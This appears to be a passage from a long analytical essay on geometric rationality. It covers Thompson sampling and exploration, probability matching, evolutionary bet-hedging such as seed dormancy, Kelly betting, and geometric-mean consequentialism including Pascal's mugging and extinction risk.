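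These guarantees don't depend on randomizing. The upper confidence bound algorithm, the best-known alternative for bandits, always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms with fewer pulls. It explores without randomizing, and its regret is also low. Randomness matters more in general environments. Cohen and colleagues see no obvious way to extend confidence bounds to them, and Leike and colleagues note that no deterministic agent can be sure of eventually acting optimally in all of them. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents the agent with the strongest guarantee there, Inq, which isn't a Thompson sampler but is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The paper proves that Inq achieves what Leike's agent fails to achieve in the detour example,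 as long as Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead.

The qualifier "from its current position" is also a serious limitation. An agent that has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward is acting optimally, because it can't do any better there. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all the traps, because they might contain hidden rewards. Their proof that the average loss per step goes to zero covers only environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Under an assumption that rules out near-maximal reward forever, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with an optimality guarantee of this kind in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either get destroyed or permanently lose the ability to destroy itself.

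In the wolves example, suppose an agent is 99% sure that wolves will eat anyone who takes the path. If it draws a hypothesis every day, it has a 63% chance of trying the path within 100 days. Trying the path is useful if there are no wolves, but disastrous if there are. Garrabrant assumes that the agent cares only about the next reward and gets good feedback on it, so in his model a mistake leads to only one bad day.

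### How efficiently does it explore?

Qu and colleagues think that the way Thompson sampling balances exploring and exploiting has been "a mystery", and they offer an explanation that has nothing to do with fairness between hypotheses. For two arms with unknown average payoffs θ₁ and θ₂, they show that Thompson sampling picks the expected reward x for the next round that minimizes

(E[max(θ₁, θ₂)] − x)² + νx

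The first term is the square of what the player loses compared with knowing the better arm, and it pushes her to exploit. The second term penalizes a high immediate reward and so pushes her to explore. Its size, ν, is the covariance between θ₁ − θ₂ and the sign of that difference. ν is large when the player doesn't know which arm is better and a mistake would lose a lot of reward, and it is zero when she is certain, so she explores less as she learns.

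They then derive the policy that minimizes the sum of squared expected losses over all rounds. It has the same form but a different ν, which depends on whether pulling the arm that pays less now would give the player more information. Thompson sampling responds only to uncertainty, even when exploring wouldn't reduce it. Suppose a player expects the first arm to pay 1, with a standard deviation of 10, and the second to pay −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first arm looks better, and pulling it would also give her far more information. But there is a 42% chance that the second arm is actually better, so a player using Thompson sampling pulls it 42% of the time.

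In simulations with two arms that each paid 0 or 1, the policy derived by Qu and colleagues had about 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. Thompson sampling gives each of the player's hypotheses its proportional share, which may be fair, but it isn't the most efficient way to find out which hypothesis is true.

### The suitcase objection

A reader of Garrabrant's post raised a more basic problem. Suppose you have a suitcase with a six-digit lock. Each turn, you can either guess the combination or pass. Guessing gives a reward of 10 if you are right and 1 if you are wrong, while passing gives 9. At the start, a guess gives only 1.000009 on average, so you should pass.

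Thompson sampling never passes, because each of the million combinations is a hypothesis, and the best action under each is to enter that combination. On average, the agent makes about half a million wrong guesses before it finds the combination. We can't defend this as exploration either. The reader suggests a version in which you also enter a guess when you pass, and learn whether it is right, but get 9 regardless. You then learn just as much by passing as by guessing, but Thompson sampling still never passes.

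Leike and colleagues give a similar example with n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives a reward slightly less than 1, one of the others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If n is 100 and the first arm gives 0.999, someone who always pulls it gets 0.1 less over 100 rounds than someone who knows the best arm. Thompson sampling gets about 50 less, because it tries about half of the other arms before finding the best one.

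The geometric expectation isn't at fault here, since plurality never passes either. The problem is that each hypothesis reports only its favourite action. An action that is nearly the best under every hypothesis counts for no more than a terrible one. If we treat the combination as a matter of chance within a single hypothesis, that hypothesis favours passing until you know the combination, and both procedures pass. (How to decide what belongs within a single hypothesis is a separate question.)

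The discussion below *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* suggests another solution, which is to drop the favourites and bargain directly over rewards. The agent would then maximize the geometric expectation, over hypotheses, of the reward each predicts. In the suitcase problem, the agent passes, because passing gives 9 under every hypothesis, while random guessing that treats the hypotheses equally gives at most 1.000009.

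But bargaining over rewards needs a zero point, and whether the agent explores depends on which one we choose. In the wolves example, if the zero point is a reward of zero, the agent always takes the road, just as an expected-reward maximizer would. Suppose instead that each hypothesis's zero point is the worst reward it predicts for any action. If the agent takes the path with probability x, the gain is 0.1x under the true hypothesis and 0.5(1 − x) under the wolves hypothesis. The weighted product of these gains is largest at x = 0.4, the same probability as in Thompson sampling. This zero point also gives the right answer for the suitcase.

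It doesn't hold up well, though. If we add a third action that pays nothing under either hypothesis, such as jumping into a ravine, the worst predicted reward becomes zero under both. The agent then stops exploring the path because of an option it would never take. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it bargains over the probability of taking each favourite action, and a probability has a natural zero. The discussion also calls this a "semi-principled" place to put the zero. However, bargaining over these probabilities also causes the suitcase problem.

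### Do people and animals explore this way?

Psychologists have studied a similar pattern of choice, called probability matching, since the 1940s. For example, a participant predicts over hundreds of trials whether a light will be green or blue, and the light is green on 70% of trials, chosen at random. Someone who always predicts green is right 70% of the time. But many people predict green on about 70% of trials and blue on about 30%, which makes them right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

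Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, paid participants real money to guess the outcomes of a binary lottery in a computer game, and found strong evidence of matching. In an experiment reported in *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, participants predicted correctly 42% of the time, but would have been right 60% of the time if they had always predicted the most frequent stimulus. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, rats chose between two reward spouts, and 60 students did a similar task with the same pairs of probabilities. The table shows the loss from matching for each pair.

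| Reward probabilities | Success rate when maximizing | Success rate when matching |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 68% |

Researchers dispute how common exact matching is. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* reports on humans and other primates, and distinguishes matching from "over-matching", which lies between matching and maximizing. For example, if green comes up 70% of the time, someone who predicts it 85% of the time is right 64% of the time.

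The simplest explanation is that matching is an error. If participants know the odds and believe that each trial is independent, they have no good reason to predict blue. But they may not believe the trials are independent. *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* describes the related gambler's fallacy, in which people expect tails after a run of heads. Someone looking for a pattern in the lights can't test her theories by always predicting green, because any pattern that fits the sequence must include blue about 30% of the time. If there were a pattern, finding it would let her predict every light correctly. On this account, her strategy is sensible, but she is wrong to think the sequence has a pattern.

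Others see probability matching as exploration. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes it mainly to exploring and to giving recent outcomes more weight. The psychologist Charles Gallistel has suggested that matching is a "hard-wired" policy that is useful because it keeps an animal sampling all its options in a changing environment.

This doesn't clearly support Garrabrant's hypothesis that evolution inclined us towards geometric rationality, because Thompson sampling doesn't recommend matching in this task. It chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, whereas 70% is the probability that the next light is green. Suppose a participant began by thinking every frequency of green was equally likely. After seeing seven green lights and three blue ones, she should think there is an 11% chance that blue is the more common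 colour, so Thompson sampling would have her predict blue 11% of the time. After 70 green and 30 blue, it would have her predict blue less than once in 10,000 trials. She also has nothing to gain from exploring, because she sees the light whichever colour she predicts. The rats had a better reason to explore, since they could only collect a reward from the spout they chose.

A participant who thinks the odds might change has a reason to stay uncertain, so under Thompson sampling she would keep choosing both options. That could explain over-matching, but her uncertainty would keep her at exactly 70% and 30% only by coincidence. We get exact matching if we treat "the next light is green" and "the next light is blue" as two hypotheses and give each one a vote for its own colour. This is the same mistake as giving each possible combination its own vote in the suitcase problem.

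The exploration account also has trouble explaining why changing the payoffs but not the probabilities would change how much people randomize. Lo and colleagues found that how much participants randomized varied with the payoff environment, as evolutionary models of probability matching predict.

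## Does natural selection favour the geometric mean?

Evolutionary models that predict probability matching start from a lineage, meaning an organism and all its descendants. This year's offspring are next year's parents, so a lineage's growth compounds, like the capital of a gambler who reinvests his winnings. In the long run, the lineage grows at the geometric mean of its yearly growth factors, which biologists call its geometric mean fitness. Selection therefore tends to favour types with a high geometric mean, but only when the members of a lineage face the same risks at the same time.

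### Good years and bad years

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and no plant can tell which is coming. A risky type of plant triples in number in a good year and falls to a fifth in a bad one, while a safe type grows by 10% every year. The risky type's growth factors have an arithmetic mean of 1.6, above the safe type's 1.1, but a geometric mean of √(3 × 0.2), or about 0.77.

A lineage that starts with N₀ members and has yearly growth factors λ₁, λ₂, …, λₜ reaches a size of

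Nₜ = N₀ × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₜ

As with the gambler's capital, the law of large numbers makes the growth per year approach G[λ], provided the years are independent.

A thousand risky plants have about 12 million expected descendants after 20 years. But if ten years are good and ten are bad, only six plants remain. Overall, the lineage has a 75% chance of ending up smaller than it began. A few extremely lucky histories account for the high expectation. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, pointed out that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches 1.

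A third type does better than both. Each of its members produces some risky offspring and some safe ones. If a fraction x of the offspring are risky, the lineage multiplies by 1.1 + 1.9x in a good year and by 1.1 − 0.9x in a bad one. The product of these two factors is largest when x is about 32%.

| Lineage | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risky | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.77 |
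| All safe | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 32% risky | 1.71 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 1.18 |

Over ten good and ten bad years, the mixed lineage grows 26-fold and the safe one less than sevenfold.

Biologists call this bet-hedging. Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, describes it as the counterintuitive idea that organisms evolve traits that reduce their short-term reproductive success in exchange for lower long-term risk. The safe type is a conservative bet-hedger because every member avoids the gamble, while the mixed type is a diversified bet-hedger because a single genotype produces different kinds of offspring. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* includes reproducing more than once and producing offspring of different sizes among its possible examples of bet-hedging.

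### Seeds that wait

The best-studied example, according to the review *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, is seed dormancy. The biologist Dan Cohen, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, with a yield that depends on the year, or stay in the soil, where some of them die. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, each germinating seed yields Y new seeds, and a fraction s of the dormant seeds survives, then the number of seeds multiplies by

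λ = gY + (1 − g)s

Suppose a year is good with probability p, and in a bad year the seedlings all die without producing seeds. If every seed germinates, the first bad year ends the lineage. Maximizing p ln(gY + (1 − g)s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − g)s) gives

g = p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s)

This is Kelly's formula again. The stake is a seed's chance s of surviving dormant in the soil, and the profit from germinating in a good year is Y − s, where Y is the number of seeds the seedling yields. If 70% of years are good, a seedling yields ten seeds in a good year, and 90% of dormant seeds survive, the best fraction to germinate is 67%. The lineage then grows about 2.7-fold a year. As the yield in good years rises, the best fraction approaches p, the probability of a good year.

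Plants can also spread their risk within a season. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* considers a plant whose early seedlings do better, except in years when good conditions start late. If early seedlings have a large enough advantage, the arithmetic mean is highest when every seed comes up early, but without dormancy the first late year wipes out the lineage. Having some late or dormant seeds would prevent this, so a plant with more dormant seeds can risk having more of the others come up early.

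### Evidence from the field

The theory predicts that species whose success varies more from year to year should keep more of their seeds dormant. Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* summarizes Venable's test of this with 21 years of data on desert annuals at Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. Growing-season rainfall drives most of the variation in reproduction, and some species are much more sensitive to rainfall than others. As predicted, the more sensitive species have lower germination fractions.

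This correlation between species has other possible explanations. Seeds might respond to signs of a good season, which would be prediction rather than hedging. Gremer, Kimball and Venable, in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, used models based on long-term data for 12 species to study both. A large seed bank might also be a cause of the variation rather than a response to it. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* suggests that species with large seed banks can tolerate mutations that make success above ground more variable, because the seeds in the soil protect the lineage.

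A more direct test compares each population with its own predicted optimum. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, studied 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana*, a Californian annual. They counted seedlings, fruits and seeds for 15 years, and buried bags of seeds in three years of experiments to measure survival and germination. Delayed germination increased long-term growth in only seven of the 20 populations. The model's optimal germination fractions were two to five times higher than the observed ones, and populations facing greater risks didn't germinate less. These plants seem to delay germination far more than maximizing the geometric mean requires. The model leaves out competition between seedlings, which could be one reason for the delay.

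Fournet, Fouville and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode*, studied a worm whose eggs can survive in the soil for years inside a protective cyst. They exposed cysts to chemicals from carrot roots, which signal that food is nearby. In cysts from the current year's crop, only 20% of the juveniles hatched, and another 60% hatched when the researchers repeated the exposure four months later. In a separate experiment, late hatchers reproduced less than early ones. On a carrot plant, 200 late hatchers produced 50 new cysts on average, compared with 61 for the same number of early hatchers. But Fournet and colleagues didn't measure reproductive success across good and bad years, so they haven't shown that the delay raises its geometric mean.

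### Where the geometric mean misleads

A new mutation starts with a single carrier, so it can die out by chance before its long-run growth rate matters. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, simulated mutants that differed in what fraction of their seeds germinated. In an empty habitat, a mutant's geometric mean was highest when about 80% of its seeds germinated, but its chance of establishing itself was highest at a much lower fraction, because extra dormancy made early extinction less likely. The *Clarkia* plants depart from the optimum in the same direction, though Smith and colleagues deliberately used very small populations to exaggerate the effect.

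The geometric mean is also an unreliable guide to how long a declining population will last. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 members and had a geometric mean growth factor of about 0.775, so all of them would eventually die out. The yearly factor was either 0.8 or 0.75 in one population and either 0.5 or 1.2 in another. After 15 generations, the more variable population was more likely to have survived. Variation can delay extinction because it allows a run of good years, which a steadily declining population never has.

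### Shared risk and independent risk

So far, a good or bad year has affected every member of the lineage. Suppose instead that each risky plant independently has an equal chance of leaving 3 descendants or 0.2 on average. In a large lineage, about half the plants do well every year and half do badly, so the lineage multiplies by about 1.6 every year. Each plant faces the same gamble as before, but the risky type now outgrows both the safe type and the mixture.

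Most real risks lie in between. Suppose the plants live in several valleys with independent weather and scatter their seeds evenly among the valleys every year. The table shows the risky type's geometric mean.

| Number of valleys | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.53 |
| Very many | 1.60 |

Two valleys are just enough for the risky type to outgrow the safe one. Adding up the survivors across places gives the arithmetic average, and multiplying the totals over time gives the geometric average. Okabe and colleagues likewise note that a population survives much better if its members disperse and experience different histories.

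In the simulations in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, bet-hedging also had no advantage when conditions changed very rapidly. The best strategy then was for every individual to suit the average conditions.

Independent risks still matter while a type is rare, because individual luck averages out only once the type is common. As Smith and colleagues explain, a mutation with a small advantage s becomes established with a probability of about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. With a 5% advantage, the probability is about 10% if the variance is 1 and 5% if it is 2.

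### How probability matching could evolve

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, use shared risk to explain probability matching. In their model, individuals choose between two actions. Each starts with an arbitrary way of choosing, which its offspring inherit exactly. The individuals don't learn or reason, but types that reproduce less successfully disappear at an exponential rate.

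For example, suppose a bird can nest on a river bank or on a hill. In dry years, which come 70% of the time, only nests on the bank succeed, and in wet years only nests on the hill do. A successful nest produces three birds. If each bird in a lineage nests on the bank with probability f, a large lineage multiplies by 3f in a dry year and by 3(1 − f) in a wet one. The geometric mean is

3 × f^0.7 × (1 − f)^0.3

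This is largest at f = 0.7, so selection favours birds that match the probabilities. Their lineage grows by a factor of about 1.63 a year. A lineage that always nests on the bank has an arithmetic mean growth factor of 2.1 a year, but it dies out in the first wet year.

A bird that nests on the hill can expect 0.9 offspring, compared with 2.1 on the bank. If floods struck nests independently, its lineage would gain nothing from its nesting on the hill, and selection would favour always nesting on the bank. Brennan and Lo describe this as the case where what is best for the individual is also best for the population.

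Exact matching also requires that nests at the wrong site fail completely. If a nest there still produces one bird, the best probability of nesting on the bank rises to 90%, and if it produces two, every bird should nest on the bank. This sensitivity to payoffs could explain the over-matching that some psychologists report, and the finding by Lo and colleagues that people randomize differently when the payoffs change.

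But people who match in the laboratory can't be following a fixed inherited probability, because their guesses depend on the frequencies in the experiment. They would have to inherit a rule for copying whatever frequency they observe. Brennan and Lo think the behaviours they derive are likely to be "primitive and nearly universal", but the simple model doesn't explain how a brain would come to apply such a rule to coloured lights, where a participant's guesses don't affect her relatives' survival.

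### Did humans evolve to be geometrically rational?

Garrabrant suggests that natural selection favours people who act like Kelly bettors, since Kelly bettors win in the long run. He cites people's apparent aversion to risk and their tendency to match probabilities, which he calls a bug. He regards the question as empirical and says he hasn't looked deeply into the data.

The hypothesis has a problem with independent risks. Our ancestors shared droughts and epidemics with their relatives, but a fall from a tree usually hurt one person. Selection for long-run growth would have favoured hedging against drought, but weighing the risk of a fall roughly by its effect on the expected number of offspring. A Kelly bettor doesn't make this distinction. She stakes 20% of her wealth at even odds on a coin with a 60% chance of winning, whether or not her relatives are betting on the same toss.

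Risk aversion also has a simpler explanation. If a person needs one meal to survive the day, a sure meal is better for her than an even chance of two meals or none. She should refuse the gamble even if selection works entirely through the arithmetic mean, because the second meal adds less to her expected offspring than the first. To support Garrabrant's hypothesis, we would need evidence that people are cautious about offspring or survival itself, or that they are more cautious about risks they share with their kin than about risks they face alone.

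Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports Kelly's reason for his rule, not Garrabrant's argument about fairness between possible selves. When a bad year kills a lineage's risky seedlings, their safe siblings exist to carry it on, whereas a bettor who stakes everything and loses has no luckier self who survives. Samuelson's objection that a person may prefer a small chance of enormous wealth doesn't apply to lineages, because nobody chooses on a lineage's behalf and the types we see today are the ones that lasted.

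### Did ideas push people away from it?

Garrabrant also thinks ideas popular around LessWrong have moved people too far from their natural inclination. He warns that his case is far from sound and some of its arguments are weak. One of the four ideas he discusses is utility theory, which rules out preferring a lottery to all its outcomes and so conflicts with Nash bargaining. The others concern how long the game will last, how large the stakes are and how likely we are to lose.

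If the world may end soon, there is little time for growth to compound or exploration to yield benefits. Garrabrant replies that there are good reasons to use Kelly betting even for a single bet, though these rely on the disputed claims of possible selves. He adds that people should be careful about abandoning a lifelong strategy in the last round.

The argument from large stakes is more interesting because it depends on the same distinction between shared and independent risk. Suppose 10,000 donors each have $100 for the same cause, and each can bet at even odds on a coin with a 60% chance of heads. One donor's $100 is far less than the Kelly stake for the whole $1 million fund, which is $200,000, so it seems that she should bet all of it. If all the donors reason this way about the same coin, the fund has a 40% chance of losing everything, but if each bets on a separate coin, it will almost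 certainly end up close to $1.2 million.

Garrabrant makes the first point, saying that this argument assumes we care about a large total but control only a small part of it. But when people reason alike, each partly decides what the others do. He accepts that the reply fails when outcomes aren't closely correlated, because the law of large numbers then brings the group back to roughly arithmetic maximization. So we need to know both whether the donors think alike and whether their bets win and lose together.

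The last idea is that we will probably fail at our most important projects, so we should take big risks and hope for luck. This can make sense, since Okabe and colleagues' doomed populations last longer with more variation. Garrabrant answers that someone who expects failure might be wrong about the situation, and that being wrong may be the best remaining hope. If they are wrong, a drastic gamble could ruin a project that would otherwise have succeeded.

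These arguments describe how a person could reason her way into arithmetic maximization. Garrabrant doesn't offer evidence that people around LessWrong take more risks than others, or that they took fewer before they encountered these ideas. He reports that many readers seemed relieved to find a justification for what they already wanted to do, but readers who felt no such relief had less reason to write to him.

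### What should a person want?

Selection explains which types of organism become common, but a person can have aims other than making her type common. If she ought to want whatever makes her lineage grow fastest, she should also have as many surviving children as she can, and few people accept that. The bird on the hill gives up more than half its expected offspring, and its lineage grows faster as a result. A person in the same position would have reason to do the same only if she cared about her lineage.

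Garrabrant's remark about practice gives a better reason to respect an evolved habit. If people are naturally better at geometric reasoning, they may make fewer mistakes by relying on it, especially when they can't calculate the odds. This is advice about how to pursue a goal with limited abilities, and someone who maximizes expected wealth could accept it.

An evolutionary explanation may even weaken the case for fairness between possible selves. Many people feel that betting everything on a favourable coin is wrong, and we might take this feeling as evidence that tails-self has a claim to some of the money. But if selection produced the feeling because cautious lineages lasted longer, people would have it whether or not tails-self had a claim.

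## Is this anything more than expected utility with a logarithm?

Maximizing the geometric expectation of a single positive quantity, such as wealth, leads to the same choices as maximizing expected utility when utility is the logarithm of that quantity. The resulting preferences therefore satisfy all four VNM axioms. But if someone maximizes a geometric average of several people's expected utilities, her choices may not maximize the expectation of any utility function.

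### One utility function

The logarithm is only one of many functions that we could use to build an average. Take any continuous, strictly increasing function φ, apply it to each possible value of u, take the arithmetic expectation, and then undo φ:

M[u] = φ⁻¹(E[φ(u)])

Mathematicians call this a quasi-arithmetic mean. If φ(x) is x, it is the arithmetic expectation, and if φ(x) is ln x, it is the geometric one. If φ(x) is −1/x, it is the harmonic expectation, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. For positive quantities, all three represent the same class of preferences, as a short proof shows:

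1. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by M[u]. Because φ is increasing, E[φ(u)] puts them in the same order. That is an ordinary expected utility, with φ(u) as the utility function, so her preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.
2. Suppose instead that she satisfies the axioms and has the utility function v. Let u = φ⁻¹(v). Then M[u] = φ⁻¹(E[v]), which puts lotteries in the same order as E[v].

The second step works only if φ can take every value of v. The logarithm can take any real value, so u = e^v always gives a geometric version. The harmonic version requires v to be negative. If v has an upper limit, we can arrange this by subtracting a constant.

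The traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can therefore describe her preferences in any of these ways:

| Average | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | 80% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Geometric | 1 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 2.23 |
| Harmonic | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |

The lottery beats Bangkok in every row because the numbers change along with the average. If she switched to another average but kept the same numbers, her preferences would change.

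Kelly betting belongs here, and Garrabrant grants that we can see a Kelly bettor as VNM-rational, with a utility that is logarithmic in wealth.

### Several utility functions

Suppose a couple, Ann and Ben, have equal weights and can choose X, which gives Ann a utility of 4 and Ben 1, or Y, which gives Ann 1 and Ben 4. They score each option by the geometric mean of their expected utilities. X and Y both score √(4 × 1) = 2. A fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 2.5, so it scores 2.5.

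No utility function can represent this preference. The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest of them. This is true whatever utilities we assign to X and Y, so taking their logarithms doesn't help.

To see where the earlier proof breaks down, take the logarithm of the couple's objective:

½ ln E[u_Ann] + ½ ln E[u_Ben]

With one utility function, the logarithm of the geometric expectation was a sum with one term per outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Here there is one term per person, and the probabilities of the outcomes are inside the logarithms. Step 1 fails because we can't rewrite the objective as E[φ(u)] for any single function u of the outcomes. (The axiom that the couple violate is independence.)

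A bargaining group isn't an expected-utility maximizer, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* correctly says in one passage. Another passage suggests that taking the logarithm of the group's score would let us represent the group as one. The logarithm does turn the product into a weighted sum, but the weights belong to the group's members instead of the outcomes.

The example depends on mixing the two kinds of average. If the couple also averaged geometrically over the coin toss, each outcome would have a single value, √(u_Ann × u_Ben), and the earlier proof would apply. X, Y and the toss would all score 2.

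The same distinction can even separate two kinds of Kelly bettor. Suppose the bettor with $100 and the 60% coin flips a separate fair coin to decide whether to stake nothing or $40 on heads. If her utility is logarithmic in wealth, she dislikes the extra risk, because the geometric expectation of her wealth is $99.88, compared with $102.03 if she always stakes $20. But if heads-self and tails-self bargain over their expected amounts of money, they are indifferent between the random stake and the fixed one, because heads-self expects $120 and tails-self expects $80 either way. To make them agree with the logarithmic bettor, we would have to count separate selves for each possible stake as well.

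### Averaging goodness itself

Consequentialists judge actions by how good their consequences are, and usually recommend the action with the highest expected goodness. In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood asks what would happen if they maximized the geometric expectation of that same quantity instead.

One of his reasons involves a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe, now and in the future, and a 49% chance of destroying it. An arithmetic maximizer accepts, because the expected amount rises by 2%. If she can repeat the gamble, she keeps accepting, and the chance that anything good remains after ten rounds is about 0.12%. A geometric maximizer refuses the first time. Harwood adds that people who take separate gambles can pool their winnings and losses, but when the whole Earth takes a gamble, there are no other Earths to share with.

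As with money, the argument from repetition is strongest if gains compound. That makes sense for a population, because the size of the next generation depends on the size of this one. It is less clear that goodness in general compounds, since saving ten people this year may not increase the number we can save next year.

Harwood denies that his proposal is just logarithmic utility. He imagines two people who agree on how good every outcome is but use different averages when they are uncertain. They make the same choices whenever they know what will happen, so he thinks it's wrong to say they have different utility functions. He also points out that a logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so saving a life would add less when ten billion other people are alive than when nine billion are. Someone might reject that claim and still want to be cautious about risk.

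A critic commenting on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, a LessWrong post on the same proposal, argued that utility is by definition whatever an agent's behaviour maximizes the arithmetic expectation of. If someone asked him for goodness values to program into a robot that would act for him, he would first ask how the robot was going to average them, then choose whichever numbers made it behave as he wanted. The post's author answered that by "utility" he meant how good an outcome is, not a summary of anyone's behaviour.

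The equivalence proof supports the critic about choices, at least when every value is positive. For the two averages to express different moral views, we need a way to say that one outcome is twice as good as another without looking at anyone's choices between gambles. For some quantities, such as the number of lives saved, we can do this by counting.

Even then, Harwood's proposal differs from Garrabrant's. In a case Harwood takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a thousand people will die unless we act. We can save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The geometric expectation of lives saved is 1 for the sure rescue and zero for the gamble, so Harwood's rule favours the sure rescue. But the gamble gives each person a 1% chance of survival instead of 0.1%, so all of them would vote for it. Averaging geometrically over people's expected utilities also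 favours the gamble, because every factor in the product is ten times as large. Harwood calls this an important criticism of his rule in such cases.

### How well does it resist Pascal's mugging?

Suppose the world has a goodness of 1, and someone offers a one-in-a-million chance of raising it to 10^30, with no change otherwise. The arithmetic expectation is about 10^24. The geometric expectation is (10^30)^0.000001, or about 1.00007, so a geometric maximizer would give up less than a hundredth of a percent of the world's current goodness for this chance.

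If she has to give something up to take the offer, she accepts only when the prize is large enough. The table shows the smallest prize she would accept, as a multiple of current goodness, for the same one-in-a-million chance.

| Share lost if the gamble fails | Arithmetic maximizer | Geometric maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 10^4,365 |
| 50% | about 500,000 | about 10^301,030 |
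| Everything | about 1 million | no prize is enough |

These thresholds are far higher, but a mugger who can promise any amount can still exceed them, as long as the geometric maximizer keeps something if she loses. Thompson sampling protects against the mugger in a different way, because in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* a hypothesis can't gain votes by predicting a larger payoff.

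The St Petersburg game, which Bernoulli discussed in 1738, has a similar problem. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite. For someone with no other money, the geometric expectation is only $4. But as *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility* explains, Karl Menger observed in the 1930s that introducing utility only moves the infinite expectation to other games. If the prizes are $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, every possibility multiplies the geometric expectation by 2, so it is infinite too.

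A limit on utility solves both problems without a product. Suppose no outcome can be more than a thousand times as good as the present. Then a one-in-a-million chance adds less than 0.001 times the present's goodness to the expectation, whatever the mugger promises, so even an arithmetic maximizer would risk at most about 0.1% for it.

Harwood replies that an arithmetic maximizer with bounded utility may still accept an almost certain loss if her utility starts low enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone at one ten-millionth would accept a near-certain halving of her utility for a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome. A geometric maximizer would refuse, since the best outcome is only ten million times as good as what she has. But halving her utility loses only a twenty-millionth of the scale. The bet looks foolish only if losing that amount is much worse when she has little utility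 than when she has more, which the arithmetic maximizer denies.

### When an outcome is worth zero

As we saw with death, any chance of an outcome worth zero reduces the geometric expectation to zero. If extinction is worth zero, a geometric maximizer is therefore indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of it, which Harwood calls "deeply unintuitive".

He suggests replacing zero with a small positive number ε, comparing two gambles by the ratio of their geometric expectations, and letting ε shrink to zero. If the first gamble has a probability p of extinction and otherwise multiplies the population by a, and the second has a probability q and a multiple b, the ratio is

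a^(1−p) ε^p / (b^(1−q) ε^q)

As ε shrinks, the ratio goes to zero if p is greater than q and to infinity if p is less than q. So the gamble with the lower risk of extinction always ranks higher, and the other outcomes matter only when the risks are equal.

This rule breaks the tie between 1% and 99%, but it still violates the continuity axiom. In Harwood's example, we choose between certainly losing 99.9% of the population and accepting a 10^−100,000 chance of extinction, with a population as large as we like if we survive. Under the rule, the certain loss is better. The rule also makes ordinary decisions depend entirely on extinction risk, because almost anything we do could change that risk slightly, and a difference in the hundredth decimal place would outweigh everything else.

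People who violate the other VNM axioms may be open to a money pump, a series of trades guaranteed to leave them worse off. Someone who violates continuity in this way is almost certain, but not guaranteed, to end up worse off. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how much this difference matters. Harwood considers the two rules equally flawed, because an arithmetic maximizer gives up too much for tiny chances of success, while a geometric maximizer gives up too much to avoid tiny chances of ruin.

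The flaws aren't quite symmetrical, though. Pascal's mugging requires goodness without an upper limit, so an arithmetic maximizer can escape it by accepting a limit. Ruin is a problem for a geometric maximizer even when goodness has an upper limit, because it takes only one outcome worth zero. She can restore continuity by raising the value of every outcome above zero, but she is then an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with a logarithm. Harwood counts it as an advantage that the product still has a value at zero while the logarithm doesn't. But if we let the logarithm of zero be minus infinity, a maximizer using the logarithm would refuse the same gambles.

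### Where is the zero of goodness?

Harwood mostly measures goodness by the number of people alive, and he assumes that all their lives are worth living. That number can't fall below zero. But most people also care about how lives go, and a world full of suffering could be worse than an empty one. The empty world is then still a meaningful zero for goodness, but goodness could be negative.

Strength of desire has the same difficulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that people understand what it means to want one thing about twice as much as another, even though VNM utility can't express this. If so, indifference is the zero point of desire, but aversions are negative.

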